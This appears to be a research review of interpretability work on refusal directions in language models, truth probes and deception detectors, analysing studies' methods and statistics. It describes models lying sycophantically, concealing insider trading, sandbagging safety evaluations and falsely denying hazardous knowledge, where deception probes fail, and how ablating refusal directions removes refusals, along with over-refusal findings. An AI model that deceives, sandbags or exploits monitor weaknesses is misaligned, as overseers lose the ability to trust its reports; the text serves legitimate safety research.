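*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things the model can't do, including requests that treat it as a human with a body. Two cover requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and the last covers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

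In Gemma, the directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to orthogonal. Noise can't explain the differences, because repeated estimates for the same category usually had cosines above 0.95. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and policy, and the other for missing abilities and unclear requests.

But two categories can have a cosine of about 0.5 without sharing a refusal signal. For ten of the 11 categories, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average of harmless prompts drawn from the same pool. Suppose the averages for two categories, *a* and *b*, and the average for the harmless prompts, *h*, are all the same distance apart. They form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from *h* to *a* and from *h* to *b* meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5. Three unrelated topics could produce that result. Son and colleagues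 avoided this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own control.

The evidence for a shared signal comes from steering. Joad and colleagues added each direction in turn while the models responded to 200 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. At high strength, nearly every direction made the models refuse nearly everything. In Gemma, all 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92 per cent on both halves. Directions are hard to tell apart when the models refuse nearly every prompt, so the results at lower strengths matter more. The directions for missing abilities and unclear requests had to be added at higher strength than the safety directions to cause refusals. With every direction, however, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, as if all the directions acted on the same signal.

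The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. Joad and colleagues asked steered models either how to steal money from an old lady or why they had hit the user. With the direction from incomplete requests, the model replied that it didn't understand. With the direction from humanising requests, it replied that it was an AI assistant and not a person. The researchers also had another language model classify the steered replies to 25 prompts per direction. In Gemma, all the refusals produced by the directions for humanising and unsupported requests cited the model's own limits. Llama and Qwen followed the pattern less closely, and often gave safety reasons whichever direction was used.

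Removing directions had less uniform effects than adding them. On a common pool of prompts that each model normally refused, removing the direction for a single category usually stopped few refusals, while removing one built from all 11 categories stopped 70 to 87 per cent. Joad and colleagues infer that refusals share a core that the single-category directions capture poorly. But the combined direction was also built with a different set of harmless prompts, which may have contributed to its success. The results also conflict with another of their tests, in which removing a safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals but left refusal rates of 30 to 50 per cent in categories unrelated to safety.

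### A shared core with a long tail

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the features behind this pattern. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often each was active just before the model refused a prompt than just before it answered a harmless one. A vector made from the top ten features steered Gemma towards refusal, and vectors made from random features had much weaker effects.

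Joad and colleagues then listed the top 1,000 features for each category, out of 16,384, at three layers of Gemma. At each layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. They call these the core. The rest, the tail, appear on only some lists and seem to correspond to particular topics or styles, such as legal disclaimers or short expressions of confusion. On this account, the directions differ because they combine the features in different proportions, and they have similar steering effects because they all include the core.

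The size of the core is uncertain. Few features are active at any one token, so a list of 1,000 may include many that barely distinguish refusals from answers. If those features tie in the ranking, they could fill the bottom of every list in the same order and inflate the overlap. The shared pool of harmless prompts could also inflate the overlap, since a feature that is rarely active on those prompts will rank higher in most categories.

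The feature labels are also unstable. GPT-4 described one feature as "Malware and doxxing requests" when shown crime prompts, and as requests to translate or transcribe attached media when shown prompts about missing abilities. The feature might respond to any need to decline, or the labels might describe the examples GPT-4 was given rather than the feature.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, is a useful case because the model has no valid reason to decline. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied it in Llama-3.1-8B with tasks such as translating a sentence about violence or judging its sentiment. They found that one direction captured refusals of harmful requests across tasks, but the direction for over-refusal varied by task.

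The average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17. Both directions are measured from the same group of answered harmless prompts, so the triangle argument applies here too, and this similarity is not clear evidence of a shared signal. Over-refused prompts also clustered with answered prompts from the same task rather than with refused harmful requests. A probe separated the two kinds of refusal perfectly from the earliest layers, but Maskey and colleagues warn that it may have detected differences between the source datasets.

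Removing the harmful-refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent. It also reduced over-refusal, but by less. Steering that took account of the task eliminated over-refusal and preserved more refusals of harmful requests. The two kinds of refusal therefore seem to share part of a mechanism, while the rest depends on the task. However, the over-refused prompts covered more kinds of task than the harmful ones, which may explain some of the extra variety in over-refusal.

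Joad and colleagues found an even weaker link in Gemma, where the direction for refusing harmless prompts (over-refusal) had a cosine of about 0.10 with the direction for refusing harmful ones. But two estimates of the over-refusal direction from different datasets had a cosine of only about 0.15 with each other, so the 0.10 is weak evidence that the two kinds of refusal have different directions.

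### Replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts

People who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts are usually seeking support, not help with a harmful act, but models sometimes refuse to engage. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested whether these refusals use the same signal as refusals of harmful requests. They computed a direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any related to suicide or self-harm, and applied it to social-media posts from three datasets.

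They examined in detail the two open-weight models that refused most often. The direction distinguished refusals from engaged replies with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. They then removed it while the models answered a selection of posts that contained many refusals. Explicit refusals fell from 20–31 per cent to less than 1 per cent in Phi-4-mini, and refusals of every kind fell from 30–39 per cent to less than 1 per cent in Llama. Removing a random direction had much smaller effects.

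This is strong evidence that a refusal signal found in one setting contributes to refusals in another, but the settings may share more than the act of declining. The direction came from harmful and harmless instructions, so it may combine harmfulness with refusal, and the models may represent a mention of suicide as harmful. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models treat the disclosures as harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion task asks the model to judge harm instead of responding to the request, and a version of it could help show whether the settings share only refusal or also harmfulness.

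Removing the direction made problems more common in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, according to another language model that checked the replies for risks such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. The models also mentioned the risk of suicide less often. Guidance written by clinicians reduced both refusals and risky replies. When Goel and colleagues kept the guidance but restored the refusal component in Phi-4-mini, refusals on Reddit posts rose from 1.7 to 10.5 per cent, but problems appeared in only 3.7 per cent of replies, compared with 44.7 per cent without the guidance. Whether a model refuses is therefore at least partly separate from how well it understands the person.

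### The act of declining and the reason for it

These studies suggest that refusals share the act of declining more than the reason for it. Steering gives the clearest support, because directions from very different categories all make a model decline, while the explanation it gives often matches the category the direction came from. This common element is absent when a model recognises that a question has no answer but answers anyway. Aaliyan's removal test is the main evidence against a common mechanism, and it leaves the claim better supported for refusals that involve sensitive topics than for those caused by ordinary gaps in knowledge.

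If the shared signal represents declining, it can't measure honesty. A model that truthfully admits ignorance and one that falsely denies having an answer are both declining, so a probe for the shared signal could give them the same score. To tell them apart, a probe would have to detect whether the model has the answer, which is part of why it declined.

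## Transfer of truth probes between datasets

A probe can distinguish an honest "I don't know" from a false one only if it detects whether the model represents a statement as true. Researchers usually train such probes on simple facts, which are easy to label, and hope the probes also work on other kinds of statement. Some studies have found a truth direction that works across topics, languages and models, but others have found probes that fail when the word "not" is added to a statement.

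### Negation and the second truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks, or probes, to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, and the probes worked on topics left out of training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. Their probes classified scientific facts with 81–83 per cent accuracy after training only on other topics. On negated versions of these facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41 per cent. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53–60 per cent.

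An accuracy of 37 per cent is worse than guessing, so the probes had learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but often with falsehood in negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties a probe could detect instead of truth, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and socially acceptable to assert". Researchers can confidently label only uncontroversial statements, and all these properties give nearly the same labels for those.

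Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation scores that add up to 1, as the probabilities of two opposites should. The probes met this condition almost perfectly but had an accuracy of only 50 to 57 per cent. They had learned to detect the word "not", and at the last layer they gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, regardless of whether the statements were true.

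Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the failure on negations. They modelled the activation at the end of a statement as

*a* ≈ *μ* + *τg* + *τpq*

Here *μ* is the average activation for the topic, *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector *g* is a general truth direction, and *q* is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. The difference between true and false statements is then 2(*g* + *q*) for affirmative statements and 2(*g* − *q*) for negated ones. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along *g* + *q*. On negated statements, its scores for true and false differ by

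2(*g* + *q*)·(*g* − *q*) = 2(|*g*|² − |*q*|²)

If *g* and *q* have the same length, the difference is zero and the probe performs at chance on negated statements. If *q* is longer, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones, which would explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result. The common direction *g* exists in both cases, but training on affirmative statements alone doesn't isolate it.

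Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from affirmative and negated statements on all but one of six topics, then tested them on the remaining topic. In Llama-3-8B, the general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on both kinds of statement. The other direction's AUROC was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. The general direction also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or". The same two-dimensional structure appeared in Gemma, Mistral and other Llama models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

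The product *τp* is positive when the statement would be true with any "not" removed. The second direction may therefore represent whether the things named belong together, as Paris and France do, before the model takes negation into account. This would fit the finding in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) that factual truth is readable in early layers but becomes distinct from affirmative or negative wording only in the middle layers. Whether a probe works on negated statements can therefore depend on the layer a researcher chooses.

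The word "universal" in the title of Bürger and colleagues' paper overstates the evidence. They accept that their analysis shows only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. After they removed the two directions they had found, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. They did not test whether changing either direction affects a model's behavior.

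Wording might also explain some transfer between datasets, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much. It trains a classifier on the words of one dataset, without any activations, and tests it on another. This classifier scores close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets, so the broad transfer they found needs another explanation. The exception is number comparisons, where a classifier trained on "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it learns that a large number followed by a small one means "true". On the same test, the published probes were 7 per cent accurate in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 55 per cent accurate in the 70-billion one. The smaller model's reversed result could therefore come from the order of the numbers. The larger model's result is close to chance but far above the 0 per cent that wording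 alone would produce.

### Right and wrong answers on different tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim against a universal truth direction. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong. They then trained a probe for each dataset to predict the mark from Qwen's activation at the end of the answer.

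Probes trained on general-knowledge datasets worked on each other's data, but most other pairs transferred poorly. The cosine between two probes was above 0.7 for one pair of general-knowledge datasets and below 0.5 for most pairs. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower cosines between directions for correct answers in science, biology and TruthfulQA. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, no cosine exceeded 0.31, and most were between −0.17 and 0.17.

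Azizian and colleagues call two directions near-orthogonal if their cosine is below 0.5, which is a loose threshold. Their activations have 3,584 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.017. Before allowing for the small number of dimensions in which activations vary, a cosine of 0.4 would be weak evidence of separation.

The transfer failures are better evidence than the cosines, but they concern a property other than truth. A model that gives a wrong answer is usually mistaken, and may represent its answer as true. A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones therefore has to detect something like the model's uncertainty, and the paper's term for such probes is "uncertainty probes". A model could well represent uncertainty differently in arithmetic and biology but represent truth the same way in both.

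They also looked for a common direction by training probes on several tasks at once. A probe trained on six datasets did clearly worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself, and a nonlinear probe did no better. In another test, they restricted the probe for the seventh task to a weighted sum of the other six probes. This also did worse than the probe trained on the seventh task, so each task has some information of its own. But the result would be the same if the tasks also shared a core of common information.

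A probe trained on all seven datasets performed about as well as the simple sum of the seven separate probes. Azizian and colleagues infer that the separate probes are nearly orthogonal, since overlapping ones would interfere when added. This argument is weaker than the preceding ones. Probes that point in similar directions would reinforce one another, so the result is also compatible with a shared direction.

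Transfer is limited even for plain true and false statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* finds that arithmetic truth keeps emerging through the late layers, unlike factual truth. It also finds that an instruction to judge correctness changes the direction a probe learns. Transfer accuracy fell to chance when judging a statement required counting over a list of more than two items, even on familiar facts. A probe can detect that a statement is false only if the model has computed this by the layer and token where the probe is applied.

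### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

In a 2026 preprint, Ying and colleagues tried to reconcile these results by proposing that models have truth directions of every degree of generality. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. Most of their experiments use the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 chat model.

Their main dataset covers five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example of a true statement |
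|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle is a polygon with three sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | If *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* equals *c*. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. |
| Ethical | "This is wrong", after a description of a wrongful act |

For the first four kinds, the user asks for a fact and the researchers insert a true or false claim as the model's reply. Another language model wrote roughly 1,200 claims of each kind, making the false ones by inserting a negation, changing a number or substituting a wrong name. The ethical set has 4,000 examples from an existing collection.

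A model lies sycophantically when it tells users what they want to hear despite having a different answer. Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a biography of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. If the model dropped its original answer and agreed with the user, they counted the reply as a lie, which happened on 8.5 per cent of questions. For each lie they built an honest control with the same question and biography, except that the user favoured the model's original answer. The model therefore agrees with the user in both cases but contradicts its original answer only when it lies.

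In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person who makes statements about the world, so the user expects false statements rather than true ones. Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies, whereas this report has so far used "lie" only for false claims. The dataset is useful because it separates whether a statement is true from whether it does what the prompt asks.

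The results of transfer were as follows:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any dataset | the same dataset, held-out examples | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | empirical truth | 0.99 |
| The five kinds of truth | sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | the five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
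| All datasets together | each dataset | about as good as the best single probe |

Transfer was good among all five kinds of truth, which is broader than the work of Azizian and colleagues would suggest. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. The value of 0.28 means the probe's ranking is reversed, as expected given the reversed labels.

### What a failed probe and a pooled probe can show

In Bürger and colleagues' negation result, probes fail to transfer even though a common truth direction exists. The same may happen with sycophantic lying if a probe trained on plain facts relies partly on features that disappear or reverse when a user states a preference.

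The pooled probe's success is weak evidence of a single truth signal, because training may have added up separate ones. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) states a standard formula that shows how easily this can happen. If a probe's scores for true and false statements are normally distributed with equal spread, then

AUROC = Φ(*s*/√2)

where *s* is the distance between the two average scores, divided by their spread, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

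Suppose ten datasets each have their own truth direction, and these directions are all orthogonal. Each dataset has *s* = 10 along its own direction, and activations vary independently with a spread of 1 along each of the ten directions. If a probe adds the ten directions, the gap between true and false statements is still 10 in every dataset, but the spread grows to √10, or about 3.2. So *s* falls to about 3.2, and the AUROC is still 0.99. If *s* started at 6, the AUROC would be 0.91. True and false statements are easy to separate in each of Ying and colleagues' ten datasets, so their pooled probe could do very well without any shared signal.

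Probes give mixed results on data left out of training. Bürger and colleagues' general direction worked on new topics within factual truth. A probe trained on four of the five kinds of truth, excluding the ethical examples, reached only 0.62 on sycophantic lying. More varied training data may still help. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) in which training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer between tasks, whereas probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 per cent of their accuracy on new ones.

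The pooled probe ranks the expectation-inverted examples correctly. A signal for literal truth alone would rank them in reverse, because it would score true statements higher in every dataset. So even if the pooled direction is one real signal, that signal can't be literal truth alone.

A probe trained on both datasets together could succeed on each by detecting only whether a reply does what the prompt asks. In a simple model, let *t* be the change in activation when a statement is true rather than false, and *e* the change when a reply does what the prompt asks rather than something else. When a user wants a fact, a true reply has both properties, so the two classes differ by *t* + *e*. Under the dishonest persona, the replies labelled honest are false but do what the prompt asks, so the classes differ by *e* − *t*. Adding the two differences cancels *t* and leaves 2*e*, so the probe could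 rely on *e* alone.

The same model predicts weak transfer between the two datasets, since (*t* + *e*)·(*e* − *t*) = |*e*|² − |*t*|², which is near zero if the two effects have similar strength. It also predicts the same gap in both directions of transfer, but the observed values were about 0.55 one way and 0.28 the other. The real representation is evidently more complicated, but the model shows why a probe that works on every dataset need not represent truth.

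### Truth or a correct reply

The transfer between ethical and factual statements raises the same problem. Models may represent moral and factual truth in partly the same way, but the probe could be detecting whether a reply is the right one to give, or whether most people would accept it. In the ethical examples, the user describes an act and the model replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", so a probe that detected either of these properties would work on the verdicts as well as on facts.

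The format does count against another explanation, that the probe only detects good conduct. Such a probe would respond to the act and give both verdicts about it the same score. To classify the replies, a probe has to combine the act with the verdict, much as it has to combine Paris with France and "not" in a factual statement.

Three kinds of examples would help to distinguish truth from a wider sense of correctness:

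- Replies that assert nothing but can still be right or wrong. If a user asks for a greeting in French, "Bonjour" is correct and "Guten Tag" is not, but neither is true or false. A factual probe that separates them is detecting correctness.
- True statements that are bad replies. If a user asks for the capital of France, "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes" is true but useless. A truth probe should score it above "The capital of France is Lyon", while a probe for correct replies has no reason to.
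- Moral statements on which people disagree, with the model's own verdict recorded beforehand. These would show whether the probe follows that verdict or the most widely accepted view.

Erasure would strengthen the first of these tests. A researcher could train a probe on correct and incorrect replies that assert nothing, erase the information that probe uses, and train a new probe on factual statements. If the new probe could still detect factual truth and transferred to ethical statements, factual and ethical statements would share something beyond correctness.

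The closest Ying and colleagues came to such a test was their expectation-inverted examples. On these, a probe for literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, because the labels are reversed, and a probe for replies that suit the prompt should have one near 1. The observed value of 0.55 fits neither, which suggests that probes trained on facts detect a mixture of the two, or that the dishonest persona disrupts both signals. Von Klinski and colleagues, including Bürger, similarly call for training data in which truth varies independently of the concepts that usually accompany it.

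### Separating general from specific directions

Ying and colleagues used two erasure procedures to look for directions of different generality. The first, their adapted form of iterative nullspace projection, isolates the most general and the most dataset-specific directions. It removes general directions, then removes those shared within groups such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth, and then trains probes on single datasets. Training on pooled datasets gave five general directions, all at right angles to one another. The first direction classified every dataset well, with accuracy ranging from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which a model conceals insider trading. The number of removals is unclear, because the paper's main text describes 14 and its appendix 21 or 22.

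The procedure shows that both general and specific directions carry information about the labels, but not that all of this information concerns truth. A "specific" direction may detect an artefact of how one set of false statements was written, such as the kinds of substitution that the language model made most often. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that generated data may contain such features. Iterative removal also doesn't settle whether the general directions are sums of specific ones. If a general direction is the sum of ten orthogonal specific directions, removing it leaves nine dimensions of the same space, from which the next general direction can be built.

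Ying and colleagues used a second procedure to look for directions between the two ends. With LEACE, they erased the information that linear probes could use to detect one kind of truth, such as definitional truth. They then trained new probes on each of the other datasets and tested each probe on all the datasets.

After the erasure, the new probes remained almost perfect on their own data, so each kind of statement has truth information outside the erased part. The probes still transferred to some of the other kinds but failed completely on others, and which transfers survived depended on what had been erased. This is inconsistent with one direction carrying all of truth, because erasing it for definitional statements would also have made the other kinds unreadable. It is also inconsistent with each kind having only its own direction, since the erasure would then have affected no other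 kind and the kinds would not have transferred to one another in the first place.

Selective failure is the best evidence for the middle of the spectrum. If erasing C stops a probe trained on A from transferring to D but not to B, then A and B share something that C lacks, while what A shared with D was also in C. To summarise these results, Ying and colleagues fitted a model in which every possible group of datasets could have its own shared subspace. The fit gave the most weight to subspaces shared by three to six datasets, including one for ethical, definitional and logical truth. The fitting method applies the same penalty to a subspace however many datasets use it, which biases it towards widely shared ones. This bias makes it more notable that the fit didn't reduce to a single subspace shared by all the datasets.

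Both earlier findings are compatible with this account. Within the same model, statements about cities and chemical elements may share much of their representation of truth, while answers to biology and arithmetic questions may share very little.

### Why the angle predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues also argue that plain cosines made truth directions look more separate than they are. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of probes, including those for definitional and empirical truth, even though transfer between those two was almost perfect. The Mahalanobis cosine, which weights dimensions by how much the test data vary along them, explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 per cent for the plain cosine. In Azizian and colleagues' data, the plain cosine explained 35 per cent.

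A value of 0.98 is close to what the mathematics requires. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* shows that, for two balanced classes with equal covariance, the Mahalanobis cosine between any probe and the best possible probe for the test data depends on just two numbers. One is *s*, the separation that the transferred probe achieves, and the other is *z*, the separation that the best probe achieves:

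cosS = (*s*/*z*) √((4 + *z*²)/(4 + *s*²))

Since *s* also determines the AUROC, the two measures have to move together. For a dataset with *z* = 4, they are:

| Separation *s* of the transferred probe | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 |

The relation between the Mahalanobis cosine and probe transfer is nearly linear, so the cosine is largely another measure of how well the probe transfers. It adds no independent evidence that two kinds of truth share a representation, and it can't offset a probe's failure to transfer. Azizian and colleagues' plain cosines may mean little, but their probes still lose accuracy when transferred between tasks.

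### Steering with general and specific directions

In Ying and colleagues' steering test, specific directions slightly raised the model's preference for correct answers (+0.05) and the general direction slightly lowered it (−0.07). If these values are natural logarithms, the specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer relative to the incorrect one by about 5 per cent, and the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent.

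The effects were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, where the model was already confident of the right answer. Steering had almost no effect where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. The specific directions that were effective mostly made the incorrect answer less likely, whereas the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the incorrect one.

Ying and colleagues suggest that perhaps only the specific directions affect the output. A narrower explanation is that the general direction did badly because it includes agreement with the user. The direction specific to sycophantic lying lowered performance even more than the general direction did, which supports the narrower explanation. Ying and colleagues report no comparison with random directions of the same length, which is needed when effects are this small.

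### Sycophantic lying before and after post-training

Models learn to be assistants during post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. To see whether these stages affect the representation of truth, Ying and colleagues compared chat models with the pretrained models from which their developers made them. They trained probes on four kinds of truth, leaving out ethical statements, and tested them on sycophantic lying:

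| Model | AUROC, pretrained | AUROC, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Transfer in the reverse direction also fell, as did the similarity between the probes. Post-training therefore seems to make the models' representations of sycophantic lying and factual truth less alike. In two Qwen models, however, the change appeared only when Ying and colleagues penalised large probe weights much more heavily, so the result depends partly on how they trained the probe.

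They suggest that this change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than pretrained ones. The comparison can't establish that, because post-training changes both the behaviour and the representation, and either change could have led to the other. The pretrained models' AUROC of 0.74 is already modest, so post-training didn't create the whole gap.

Sycophancy may also be too broad to count as one kind of lie. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined three proposed forms of it in 948 situations involving social pressure. The replies were so similar that a text-only classifier was right 57.8 per cent of the time, but a linear probe separated the three forms perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from information in the activations about the situation that prompted the reply. But if the forms differ internally, the weak transfer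 from factual truth to expert users' multiple-choice answers may not extend to flattery or to giving way under repeated pressure. In contrast, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues for a circuit shared by sycophancy and lying. The two views are compatible if the same components produce both behaviours but write their outputs along different directions.

A more basic doubt is whether these replies are lies. The opinion of a user who claims a doctorate and years of work in the field is evidence about the answer, and a model that changes its answer because of it may represent the new answer as true. A truth probe would then be right not to flag the reply. The model changed its answer more often when it had been less confident, as one would expect from reasonable deference. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered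 correctly, or only those on which its confidence had been above 50 per cent. But both filters rely on measurements taken before the model read the expert's opinion. A better check would leave the opinion in the prompt and ask the model which option the official answer key would mark as correct. If the model named its original answer but agreed with the user in its reply, the case for calling the reply a lie would be much stronger.

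## Tests of probes on lies that models tell

A lie detector has to distinguish lies from mistakes, so separating true statements from false ones is not enough. Researchers have therefore trained probes to detect lying or deception and tested them on falsehoods that models produced themselves. The probes do much worse on these than on prepared statements, and in some tests they score lies as more honest than honest replies.

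### Truth, lie and deception probes

The probes differ mainly in their training examples:

| Probe | Typical training contrast | What it should detect |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe | true statements and false ones | whether a statement is true, whoever makes it |
| Lie probe | honest replies and replies that contradict what the model believes | whether the model is asserting something it represents as false |
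| Deception probe | the same statement after an instruction to be honest and after one to be deceptive | whether the model intends to mislead, even if nothing it has said is false |

Researchers use the terms "deception detector" and "lie detector" loosely. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that some probes presented as deception detectors were trained on data suited to a lie detector.

Many tests insert a prepared statement as the model's reply. These statements are easy to label, but the model did not generate them and may process them as it would someone else's error. Lies that the model writes itself, called on-policy lies, are closer to what a detector would encounter in use. They are harder to test with, because the researcher has to establish what the model believes before labeling a reply a lie. The model also determines which questions it lies about and how it words its lies,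 so lies and honest replies may differ in topic and wording, and a probe may respond to those differences rather than to deception.

### Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a deception probe on pairs of instructions in 2025. Each factual statement is inserted as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The probe learns to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations over the statement.

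The method leaves out the last five tokens. In a sentence about the blue whale, the probe might receive activations only up to "The blue whale is the", before the sentence is true or false. It should therefore learn to detect an intention to deceive rather than a falsehood. But it could also learn any other difference that the two instructions cause in the activations.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. It also flagged fiction and role-play that deceived nobody. The team reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later found an error in how the released code set the alarm threshold, and the corrected figure was 73.2 per cent. The error would not affect the AUROC,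 which does not depend on a threshold. But the early success does not hold for every model. When Natarajan and colleagues used the same kind of probe on Gemma-2-9B, its AUROC on deliberate underperformance was only 0.518.

### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test detectors on a wider range of lies that models generate themselves. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Its seven datasets differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. Five use ordinary chat models, and two use models fine-tuned to lie.

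The benchmark treats what a model consistently asserts without pressure to lie as the model's belief. A wrong answer that the model gives both with and without pressure counts as a mistake. If pressure makes the model change an answer it otherwise gives consistently, the new answer counts as a lie.

The benchmark's standard probe uses instruction pairs like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It averages activations over the reply at layer 20 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Al Zami and colleagues trained another probe the same way at layer 40. The table gives the AUROC of both probes on six of the seven datasets. The remaining one uses models fine-tuned to answer falsely when a trigger appears in the prompt.

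| Dataset | What the model lies about | Lies among all Llama replies | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | itself, such as whether it is human, after a prompt to convince the user | 167 of 267 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | facts about the world, after an instruction to deceive | 3,045 of 5,432 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | its own misconduct | 423 of 1,080 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
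| Harm-pressure choice | the answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 134 of 2,134 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 139 of 2,139 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Gender secret | whether it knows the user's gender, which fine-tuning taught it to hide | not given | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The layer-20 probe did well where a prompt encouraged the lie, the situation most like its training data. It ranked lies below honest replies on the harm-pressure prompts, which contain no such encouragement. A language model given the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it could not detect false denials of hazardous knowledge, because the transcripts don't show what information the tested model has.

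Changing the layer reversed two of the results. The score on insider trading fell from 0.93 to 0.34, while the score on the knowledge report rose from 0.12 to 0.94. If both probes detected one deception signal, changing the layer might weaken or strengthen it, but should not reverse the ranking on one dataset and correct it on another. It is more likely that each probe mixes several signals and that the mixture changes with depth.

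### False denials of hazardous knowledge

The knowledge report is a real version of the opening toxin example. The model reads a hazardous question with four answers and has to say only whether it knows the right one. A denial is a lie if the model has otherwise shown that it knows. The reply therefore involves harm, refusal, knowledge and lying at once.

Reversing the layer-20 probe's scores would turn its AUROC of 0.12 into 0.88, so the probe detects something strongly related to the labels.

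The wording of the replies is enough to explain this. In Llama's data, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, whereas only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies do. Suppose that a detector ignores activations and gives every denial a score of 1 and every other reply a score of 0. A lie outscores an honest reply if the lie is a denial and the honest reply is not:

(125/139) × (1,865/2,000) ≈ 0.839

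The two replies tie in another 15.5 per cent of pairs, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.839 + 0.077 = 0.916, as Al Zami and colleagues also report. A detector that gives denials the lower score instead has an AUROC of 1 − 0.916 = 0.084. So a probe can get a value close to 0.12 just by scoring "I do not know" as more honest than "I know", even if it detects nothing about lying.

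A probe trained on instructions might do this because declining a hazardous question resembles the good conduct of an honest assistant, or it might do so by chance. At layer 40, 2.5% of random directions had an AUROC above 0.926 on this dataset. Reversing a random direction gives another random direction, so about as many must fall below 0.074. If layer 20 is similar, an AUROC of 0.12 is within the range that unrelated directions produce.

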